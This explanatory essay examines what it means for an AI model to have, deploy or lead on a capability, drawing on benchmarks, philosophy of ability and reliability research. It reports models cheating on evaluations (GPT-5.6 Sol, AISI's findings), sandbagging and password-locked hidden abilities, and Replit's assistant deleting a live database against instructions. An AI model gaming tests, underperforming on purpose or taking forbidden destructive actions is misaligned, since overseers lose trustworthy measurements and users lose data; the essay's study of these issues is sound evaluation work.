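# What It Means to Pass an AI Capability Threshold: Having a Capability, Being Able to Deploy It, and Judging Who Is Ahead

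## What it means to say that a country or lab has passed a threshold

A capability threshold in artificial intelligence (AI) is a stated level of ability or use that, once reached, changes a judgement or requires an action. AI companies set such thresholds in their safety policies and promise extra precautions once a system reaches them. Other thresholds mark milestones, the best known being "artificial general intelligence". People use similar language to compare rivals, as when a newspaper reports that one company has passed another or that China has passed the United States.

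Saying that a country or lab "has" a capability can describe several situations. A system may have done something once in a test, or it may do it nearly every time. Its owner may be able to deploy it tomorrow, or millions of people may already be using it. A reader who assumes the wrong situation can badly misjudge how much danger there is or how much time is left.

### The basic vocabulary

Most of the systems at issue are models. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a developer has computers adjust those numbers until the program does well at predicting text or solving problems. People can then run the model by giving it an input, such as a question, from which it computes an output. Training is a large one-time expense for each model, while every run adds a small cost. The computing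 power used to run a model is called inference compute. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task in many steps. The software that connects them is called a harness.

A lab is any organisation that trains AI models, whatever its size, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Moonshot AI in Beijing. A lab releases a model when it offers it to the public, and may use the model internally before then. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the lab has published, so anyone can download and run it. A closed model stays under its developer's control, and customers pay for access. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The frontier is the best performance reached by any model in a stated group at a stated date. The group matters because the best released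 model may be well behind the best unreleased one.

### Reaching a level and overtaking a rival

Suppose a firm has built a prototype car battery that fully charges in five minutes, but has no factory that could make it. Saying that the firm has reached five-minute charging compares it with a fixed mark, while saying that it has passed its rival compares two firms on one measure at one date. Neither claim implies the other, because a firm could lead the industry with a seven-minute battery if nobody had reached five minutes, or it could reach five minutes a year after everyone else.

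An AI model can also lead the field without reaching a given threshold. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where Hong works. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's own index of capabilities.

Claims of overtaking also go out of date faster than claims of passing a threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for "model intelligence" in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026). Its rank fell because American companies had released newer models, but it could still reach the same level of capability as in July.

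To claim that one country or lab has overtaken another, we need to compare their work at the same stage of development. A battery firm that compares its own prototype with the battery its rival sells in shops may look far ahead, even if the rival has an equally good prototype in its laboratory. Comparing one lab's unreleased model with another's released model is the same mistake.

### Four senses of "has it"

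An AI capability is *demonstrated* when a model has done the task at least once under test conditions, and *dependable* when the model does it on nearly every attempt. In the battery firm's case, five-minute charging is demonstrated if one battery did it on one afternoon, and dependable if the firm's batteries do it day after day.

The chance that a system succeeds at least once can be much higher than the chance that it succeeds every time. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights and succeeds 70% of the time. Over three attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.7³, or 34.3%.

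Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured the difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time on 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks but on all 20 attempts on only 10.93%. Claude Opus 5 had the best average success rate, 66.5%, and got all 20 right on 47.53% of the tasks. If every attempt had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have done so on only about 0.03% of them, so its failures must cluster. It does some tasks almost every time and others rarely or never. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports both a ceiling, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once, and a floor, the share that it solves every time. In that paper, Qwen3.5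 solved seven tasks at least once and none every time.

The battery becomes *deployable* when the firm has a factory, raw materials, a safety certificate and a price that carmakers will pay. An AI capability is deployable when it can be put to its intended use now, which means it is dependable, affordable, permitted and supplied with enough computing power. Price alone can determine whether a capability is deployable. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a post from a company that tests and ranks models, gives GPT-6.2 Sol the same overall score as OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. A business that could not afford to use the older model for a job may be able to afford the newer one.

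Finally, the capability is *adopted* when many people or organisations regularly use it: five-minute batteries in ordinary cars on ordinary roads.

These do not always happen in order, because people often adopt undependable tools. A programmer who can quickly see whether code works may welcome a model that succeeds half the time, since a failed attempt wastes only a minute. Failures are more serious for an insurance company doing the kind of work that Li and colleagues tested, where a failed attempt can change the wrong customer's record and trying again does not undo the change.

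### The blanks in the sentence

A complete claim fills seven blanks:

- who
- at which task
- with what success rate
- under what conditions
- at what cost
- by what date
- on what evidence

A firm's claim that "the battery charges in five minutes" might mean only that, according to its own engineers, three of its four prototypes did so in March, in a warm room, on a charger that costs more than the car.

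*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 284 tasks of three kinds: answering questions about a body of code, writing tests for it, and reorganising it without changing what it does. The same results can support both the claim that OpenAI has passed Anthropic at coding and the denial of that claim. Both labs have since released newer models.

| Blank | Filled so that the claim is true | Filled so that the claim is false |
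|---|---|---|
| Who | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 against Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | the same |
| Task | the 284 tasks of SWE Atlas | the same |
| Success rate | average over three attempts | the same |
| Conditions | each model in its own lab's harness | both models in one minimal harness |
| Cost | left out of the comparison | the same |
| Date | May 2026 | the same |
| Evidence | one benchmark, from the company Scale AI | the same |
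| Result | OpenAI 43.5%, Anthropic 41.9% | OpenAI 38.0%, Anthropic 38.9% |

Only the conditions differ. Someone choosing a product should probably care about the first column, because the product comes with its harness. The second column is the relevant one for judging which lab trained the better model. The order flips again if the required success rate also changes. In the shared harness, GPT-5.4 solved 28.9% of the tasks on all three attempts, and Opus 4.7 solved 27.1%. Gaps this small do not show who is ahead. The margin of error on the averages is about 3.3 points either way, and Raghavendra and colleagues call the two models practically tied in the shared harness.

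Leaving out cost can be just as misleading. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 67 on a coding index in September 2026, about the same as Claude Fable 5, at less than half the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led that index with 70. Anthropic was therefore ahead for customers who wanted the best result at any price, but OpenAI had a good case with those concerned about cost.

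A general lead is weak evidence of a lead in coding. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 on Epoch's overall index, but 164 to 167 on software engineering. Coding itself also covers several different skills. The coding index described in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* gives equal weight to three benchmarks, one of which consists of technical questions and answers. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower on the index than the model before it, mainly because it scored 14 points lower on those questions, where it more often left out key facts. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that means it got worse at coding.

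Judgments about who is ahead also depend on the choice of evidence. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first overall and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they called it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark covers the eleven fields in which they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government and real estate. Both rankings can be correct because they average different things.

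### When the disagreement is about a word

Some disputes over who has passed whom are therefore about the word "passed". Philosophers call a dispute verbal when the two sides agree on the relevant facts and differ only over how to describe them. In William James's classic example, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them, and the dispute is over whether he goes round the squirrel. It ends once someone distinguishes two meanings of "go round". The man does go round the squirrel if that means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

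David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), offers a test for less obvious cases. It does not require anyone to define the disputed word, which people often do badly. Instead, the two sides stop using the word and look for a sentence they still disagree about, where settling that disagreement would help settle the original one. If they find such a sentence, the dispute is substantive; otherwise it is about the word, except in rare cases where the language has no other way to state the issue. A dispute over whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer is substantive, because the parties will still disagree about whether he used the knife. With "Pluto is a planet", it is much harder to find any remaining disagreement.

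In an invented example, American labs have the highest-scoring models, but Chinese factories use AI more than American ones do. (Published figures for the actual gap between China and the United States conflict; China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent.) Mei says that China has passed the United States in AI, and Tom says that it has not. They are then asked to restate their claims without "passed" or near-synonyms such as "ahead" and "leading". Mei says that Chinese factories use more AI, Tom says that the highest-scoring models are American, and each agrees with the other. If neither has anything to add, they never disagreed about AI, because Mei was talking about adoption and Tom about test scores.

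More likely, one of them does have something to add. Tom might think that American factories will catch up within a year, since the better models are already on sale. Mei might think that retraining workers and rebuilding production lines will take ten years. This is a real disagreement about how quickly use follows capability, and evidence can help settle it. Chalmers calls such disputes partly verbal, and the test is especially useful for them because it gets the two people to argue about what they actually disagree on.

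The same exercise is useful when people agree. Two officials may both accept that "China has passed us" while one is preparing for better hacking tools and the other for cheaper exports. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recommends much the same method in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He suggests asking people what they expect to see without letting them use certain terms, including "Artificial Intelligence", because their expectations may well conflict.

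One should not be too quick to call a dispute verbal, though. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that anyone who says this of a philosophical debate bears a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers tend to choose their words with care and the charge implies that their debate is pointless. Headlines about the AI race deserve less benefit of the doubt. Still, the only way to find out whether a dispute is verbal is to restate it without the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains.

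Mei and Tom could agree on every fact about scores and factories and still give a minister opposite advice, because they may still disagree about which sense matters. Chalmers allows that the parties may differ over which sense is the one "that matters for purpose X", and they can then argue about that openly. A model that breaks into a system once in twenty attempts may be alarming enough for a minister preparing for cyberattacks, since an attacker can often try again. But if the minister is forecasting factory wages, a capability that nobody uses will not affect them.

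Sometimes people can't set the word aside because a rule contains it. Chalmers gives the examples of laws, contracts and promises, where the meaning of "murder" or "marriage" has serious consequences for people who may agree on everything else that happened. If a company has promised to add safeguards once its model "reaches" a threshold, whether it has to act depends on whether a single success in a test counts as reaching it.

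## What it is for an AI model to have a capability

Whether a single success counts as reaching a threshold depends on what it takes to be able to do something. Philosophers have argued about that since at least the eighteenth century, nearly always about people, but much of their work also applies to AI models.

### Ability in people

A trained tennis player who is miles from the nearest court and has no racket has learned to serve and has done it many times, but she cannot serve right now. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), she has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which she has only when nothing prevents her from serving. Similarly, if a power cut shuts down the data centre that runs a model, the model keeps its general ability to write code but loses the specific one. Calling a capability deployable comes close to saying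 that the model has the specific ability.

Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six, in a thin sense, because she did it. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls this a simple ability, and keeps the term "intentional ability" for cases where the person has some control over the result. A model that has done a task once may have succeeded by luck, and so have shown only a simple ability.

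It is just as easy to read too much into a failure. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her use of it on a given occasion. A tired speaker can stumble over sentences in a language she knows well.

According to the conditional analysis, the best-known account of ability, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This is right in most everyday cases. For example, most people would raise an arm if they tried, but would not lift a car.

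Keith Lehrer found a case that the conditional analysis gets wrong. He imagined a man with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If the man chose to take one, he would, so the conditional analysis implies that he is able to. But he is unable to take one, because he cannot bring himself to choose to.

A good golfer who misses an easy putt poses the opposite problem for the conditional analysis. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have made the putt if she had tried, yet she surely had the ability to make it. One reply is that she has the general ability, and that the conditional analysis was only ever about the specific one. On Romy Jaster's view, a person can do something if she succeeds in enough of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to, so a single putt, made or missed, proves little. This view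 suits AI models well, because testers can run a model many times and count how often it succeeds. In its simplest form, though, it still wrongly implies that the man with the sweets has the ability, because he would succeed whenever he intended to.

### Carrying the idea over to models

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts the conditional analysis to AI models. Its running example is Kevin, a man who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

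Anyone testing Kevin must first define success by choosing some vases and a way to mark his verdicts. If all the vases come from the Yuan dynasty, his score may be poor evidence of his ability to spot Ming forgeries. To test whether a model can add two-digit numbers, one can draw pairs of them and mark an answer right when it equals their sum. Success is harder to define for most capabilities. Harding and Sharadin doubt that there will ever be a good standard test for writing beautiful poetry.

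The tester also has to separate the model from its surroundings. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model. They treat the prompt's wording, the method for choosing each next word, the harness and any filters as background conditions, like the light in Kevin's room and the time he gets with each vase.

Because Kevin could guess one vase correctly, they require reliable success over many questions. They illustrate this with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every word at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of producing a correct proof, but nobody would say that it can do mathematics. The reliability required depends on the task. For something harmful, such as producing hate speech, they allow that even one situation where the model does this may be a concern.

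Kevin might also fail because the room is dark, and that should not count against him. So a natural definition is that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that most AI researchers use a definition like this, and that it counts too many things as capabilities.

Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, then asks for 23 + 34, and the model outputs 57. Or suppose he tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to output 57. Both answers are correct, but neither is evidence that the model can add. The user could even get correct answers every time with the first method by putting the right answer in each instruction.

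Researchers have found the same problem in real models. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, but largely by using crude shortcuts, such as checking how many words the statements shared. Its scores fell when researchers tested it on examples they had written to make these shortcuts fail. GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard set of questions about cause and effect. Kevin would be doing much the same if he had already seen all the vases with their labels on.

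To fix this, Harding and Sharadin bring back the idea of trying. In their sense, a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They do not claim that models have a will, and their account does not depend on the word "trying". Their behavioural test is that the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when he changes something that does not. If 23 is changed to 24, a model that is adding will output 58, while a model that is following the instruction to output 57 will still output 57. If the symbol is replaced with the word "plus", a model that is adding will output 57 again, while one that is picking numbers at random probably will not.

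Their definition is therefore that a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. To find out whether a model can add, a tester would:

1. write many addition questions, with a rule for marking them
2. choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts
3. run every question under each set
4. throw away the outputs on which the model was not trying to add, using a test chosen in advance
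5. conclude that the model can add if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably gets the remaining questions right, and otherwise that it cannot.

Discarding outputs may leave too few to work with. METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke the rules of METR's software tests more often than any public model the group had tried in the same harness. METR measures a model's performance by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the horizon was about 11.3 hours if the rule-breaking runs counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Harding and Sharadin's protocol seems to call for discarding such runs, since the model was exploiting a loophole and not doing the task,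 but that would have removed data from some of METR's most informative tasks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked for cheating sometimes attempted it. AISI staff read transcripts by hand so that successful cheating does not inflate the results they publish.

Lehrer's red sweets have a counterpart in AI models trained to refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin think this training mostly changes how often a model tries, and doesn't change what it would achieve if it tried. A cleverly worded prompt or a little further training often brings the behaviour back. But suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could ever get the model to try to produce hate speech. It would then be odd to say that the model could still produce it, even though it might be true that it would succeed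 if it tried. Harding and Sharadin mention an amendment that counts only actions practically available to the model, which for a text model would mean outputs it has some real likelihood of producing. This seems right to me only as a matter of degree, since "no prompt" in practice means none that anyone has found.

### The model, its user and its setting

Even if a model cannot write malicious software by itself, inexperienced programmers may be able to write it with the model's help. Harding and Sharadin treat "the model can" and "people can, using the model" as separate claims, and leave open how the two are related. A model may also be able to do things that few of its users could get it to do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that malicious users differ in their technical skill, in whether they know enough about the subject to judge an answer, and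 in how much computing power they can afford.

The setting matters as much as the user. An auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has memorised can safely employ him to spot forgeries, even though Kevin has no general ability to spot them. Harding and Sharadin call this a deployment-specific ability. A test for such an ability should use the kinds of question the model will be asked in that setting, and vary only what can vary there. On a commercial website, usually only the prompt can vary, because the company controls everything else.

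A setting can also prevent a model from using a general ability. Suppose a company puts a perfect filter between its model and the public, so that no harmful answer gets through. The model keeps its general ability to produce such answers, but the model and filter together cannot deliver one. Philosophers call this masking. For example, a glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although it would not break if struck. Anyone who can run the model without the filter can use its general ability to produce harmful answers.

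The same reasoning applies to comparing models, because identical conditions may suit one model better than the other, just as a dim room would favour the vase expert with better eyesight. Harding and Sharadin would have testers find the best conditions for each model, as long as the model is really trying to do the task under them. That complicates the comparison on SWE Atlas, where GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.7 when each ran in its own lab's harness and trailed very slightly when they shared one. Sharing a harness prevents either model from benefiting from a better harness, but the shared harness may still suit one model more than the other. The best test of the two models' abilities would run each in the harness that suits it best, regardless of who wrote it.

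### What a failed test leaves open

Finding one set of conditions under which a model reliably succeeds is enough to show that it has a capability, but showing that it lacks one would require ruling out every set of conditions, and nobody can try them all. This is a weakness in the last step of Harding and Sharadin's protocol, because a conclusion that a model cannot do something is only as reliable as the search for conditions under which it can. A low score is normally a lower bound on what the model can do.

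Elicitation is the attempt to raise that bound by getting the model to perform as well as it can. Testers may write better prompts, give the model a command line or internet access, generate many answers and pick the best, or have several copies criticise each other's work. AISI cites research finding that the improvement can match what a developer would get from five to twenty times as much training compute. AISI notes elsewhere that testers can't tell from a pass rate alone whether further engineering would get the model through more tasks. A bug in the test can also hide an ability completely.

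*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of one form of elicitation, giving models more computing power to work with. The study ran six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in the same harness. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five attempts the harness told the model whether each answer it submitted was right, and in the other five it did not. The models could keep submitting new answers until they ran out of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. On some benchmarks, the token budgets were far larger than usual.

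| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | work on a command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
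| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

On HealthBench, extra tokens added almost nothing, but letting the models submit several answers and counting the best one added 14.2 points. So even when extra tokens barely raise a score, that score may not be the models' limit. McFadyen and colleagues caution that other harnesses or tools might produce larger gains on any of these benchmarks.

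Some of the improvement would be hard for an ordinary user to obtain, because a user who cannot recognise the right answer gets less out of the same model than one who can. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the harness gave the model feedback on whether it was right, and 8.3 points without this feedback. Even without feedback, a run counted as a success if any answer in it was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

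On hacking tasks the effect can be larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models' time horizon, measured here at an 80% success rate, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when testers raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million. AISI also has a long simulated attack that no model completed with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 20 million would have recorded only failures and might have concluded that the capability did not exist. METR (2026) observes that a single score is fine when a larger budget barely changes it.

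### When testing can set an upper limit

People responsible for safety often need to show that a model cannot do more than a certain amount of harm. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines when testing can support such a claim.

The test replaces the real threat with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. If a hundred full-time contractors cannot get a model to help with an attack, a lone terrorist with less skill and less time probably cannot either. This inference holds as long as the model and the tools and methods for working with it stay fixed, but people invent better harnesses and better ways of training. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can repeat the test periodically and step in if the results get worse. Once the parameters are public, the stand-in would have to match everyone who might ever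 work on the model, including people using methods that do not exist yet.

The model may also perform below its ability. Training may have made it averse to dangerous tasks, or it may imitate what a human would write when it could do better by its own methods. It might also do badly on purpose to look safe, which researchers call sandbagging. Redwood Research discusses training a copy of the model on similar tasks until the underperformance disappears. This supports an upper limit on the model's ability only if a model that would sandbag on the test also sandbags on the training tasks, and the training stops it from sandbagging.

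Either condition can fail. A developer with ten dangerous tasks might train the model on five and test it on the other five, while the model sandbags on only one task, which is in the test set. Or human graders might be unable to tell a mediocre answer from the best one the model could give, so training would not reward the best one.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested several methods of drawing out a hidden ability. The researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Better prompts worked on multiple-choice questions. On a coding task, only further training worked on the models that the researchers had made most resistant, so a tester relying on prompts alone would have underestimated what those models could do. Redwood Research cautions that a model trained to underperform may differ from one that came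 to do so by itself, so a method that passes such a test could still fail on a model of the second kind.

### One success in ten: the test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 a few days after its release (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The longest exercise, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The two best models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten.

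Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed reported that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 does not mean the model was halfway through the work. It was also well behind on a separate set of 41 tasks, where it never achieved the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved on an average of 20 tasks.

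With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide: about 0.3% to 45% for one success, 26% to 88% for six, and 35% to 93% for seven. Models whose intervals overlap can still differ in ability. If two models had the same success rate, a split at least as lopsided as one against seven would occur only about 2% of the time, and one against six about 6%. Together with the step counts, this is good evidence that Kimi K3 was worse at the exercise, but weak evidence about how much worse.

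To judge whether Kimi K3 has the capability, suppose that each of its n attempts succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that every attempt succeeds is pⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | Success on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
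| 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 99.999% | 2.8% |

The middle column matters to an attacker who can retry. Twelve attempts with Kimi K3 would give him about the same chance of at least one success as one attempt with the best model, and 22 attempts would give him a 90% chance. He would probably know when an attack had worked, so he could stop at the first success. Retrying then becomes part of the background conditions, under which he succeeds reliably. Retrying need not be expensive. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

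A company might run Kimi K3 once a year to check whether an intruder could get through its network. If there is a way in, the model will miss it nine times out of ten. Kimi K3 does not have the capability for this company's purposes, because the company can't tell whether the network is secure or the model missed the way in.

AISI and CAISI concluded that the model is "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. I think "capable" is a fair word to use for an attacker. A model is very unlikely to complete a long chain of difficult steps by luck, so even one success is strong evidence that it was doing the task rather than stumbling on the answer. One success is much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed again.

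However, the 65% estimate is very uncertain. The confidence interval for p puts the chance of at least one success in ten attempts anywhere from about 3% to nearly 100%. The attempts also may not be independent. If Kimi K3 could always get through one network in ten and never through the other nine, ten attempts on a randomly chosen network would still have only a 10% chance of at least one success.

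The model could also retry without consequence, because the simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools and the test did not penalize actions that would set off an alarm. In a real company, the first failed attempt might prevent any more. The designers had also built in a route for the attack, which a real network may not have.

But people may be able to get more than one success in ten from Kimi K3. AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary, and they could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. AISI has said that its tests of other open-weight models probably underestimate those models slightly, because its staff did not try to get the best performance from each one. It also could not tell whether models that stalled partway through the simulated attack lacked the hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Better harnesses might help if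 the problem was planning. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 more fully once Moonshot published the model's parameters, but had listed no such test among its posts by late October.

The comparison with American models measured general ability. AISI and CAISI switched off those models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, but the public versions have safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An attacker with no special access might therefore get further with Kimi K3 than with a better model that refuses to help, but the test did not measure this.

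## What more is needed before a capability can be deployed

Suppose an insurance company wants an AI agent to settle small claims, and the agent settles a few correctly in a trial. That demonstrates the capability, but the company also needs the agent to be dependable and to cost less than it saves. There has to be enough computing power to run it. It also has to work with the company's software and staff, have adequate safeguards, and be legal to use. Failing to meet any one of these conditions can stop the project.

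### Dependability

If only dependability is missing, the company's agent is cheap, legal and connected to the systems it needs, but it sometimes pays the wrong people. The failure rate a user can tolerate depends on the job. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A test with a few hundred tasks could not show that an AI agent is that safe.

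Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power and similar industries judge reliability. They divided reliability into four dimensions and defined twelve metrics to measure them, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | whether the agent takes the same kinds of action each time |
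| Consistency | Order of actions | whether it takes them in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | how steady the cost, time and number of tool calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | how much of its accuracy survives when tools time out or return errors |
| Robustness | Environment | how much survives when data formats or field names change |
| Robustness | Prompts | how much survives when the user words the request differently |
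| Predictability | Calibration | whether the agent is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident |
| Predictability | Discrimination | whether it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong |
| Predictability | Brier score | how close its confidence comes to the actual result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | the share of tasks on which it breaks no rules |
| Safety | Harm | how mild the violations are when it does break a rule |

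To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each of T tasks several times and records p̂, the share of attempts that succeed. The score is the average over all the tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²:

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on three of five attempts at a task gets a consistency score of (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 for that task. Four successes give 0.36 and five give 1. Zero successes also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. With only five attempts, the formula scores erratic agents slightly too high. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but would average 0.2.

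An agent that always fails can score well, so the metric alone doesn't show whether an agent is good. It is useful for comparing agents with the same success rate. Suppose two agents each settle 60% of claims correctly. One gets every car claim right and every other claim wrong, so it scores 1. The other gets three out of five right on every kind of claim, so it scores 0.04. The company could deploy the first agent now by sending it only car claims, but it couldn't safely give the second agent any group of claims.

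Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, and another model judged whether it had broken any rules.

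Accuracy rose steadily over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could do a task often failed to do it again, and they tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a problem. Newer models judged their overall success rate better and broke fewer rules. On GAIA, however, they had become no better at telling which tasks they would get wrong, which is what a supervisor would most like to know.

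The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster. The score rose so little partly because most models already handled tool faults and changed formats well, and those two metrics make up two-ninths of it. The study also included only 26 airline tasks and ran each benchmark with a single harness. Newer models have since overtaken the most recent ones it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Still, the low outcome consistency does not depend on how one averages the metrics, and it agrees with what Li and colleagues found on business tasks.

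*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, supports the same conclusion. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Even a 3% error rate matters in a long job, because a model with that error rate on each step would have only a 54% chance of getting twenty independent steps right.

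Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. An insurer should probably worry more about an agent that reads photographs of dented cars than about one that reads letters.

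### Would a more capable model be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that we can't count on greater capability to make models reliable, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. They accept that a perfect model would be reliable, since a model that gets everything right is consistent by definition.

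This reply works better for benchmarks than for jobs. Insurance claims do not get harder when labs release better models, so an agent's success rate on them could approach 100%, and outcome consistency would then have to rise too. If the average success rate over a set of tasks is a, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², because the average of several squares is never less than the square of their average. At a success rate of 95% it is at least 0.81, and at 99% at least 0.96. The objection is therefore correct for this metric as long as the work stays the same.

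It is less convincing about the others. A model can do very well on a benchmark and much worse when a customer words the same request differently. A success rate also leaves out how bad the failures are. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database after its user had told it not to. An agent that did this on one task in a thousand and did everything else perfectly would have a success rate of 99.9%, but few companies would give it access to their records.

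### Who checks the work

The reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but Rabanser and colleagues consider it too unreliable to work alone.

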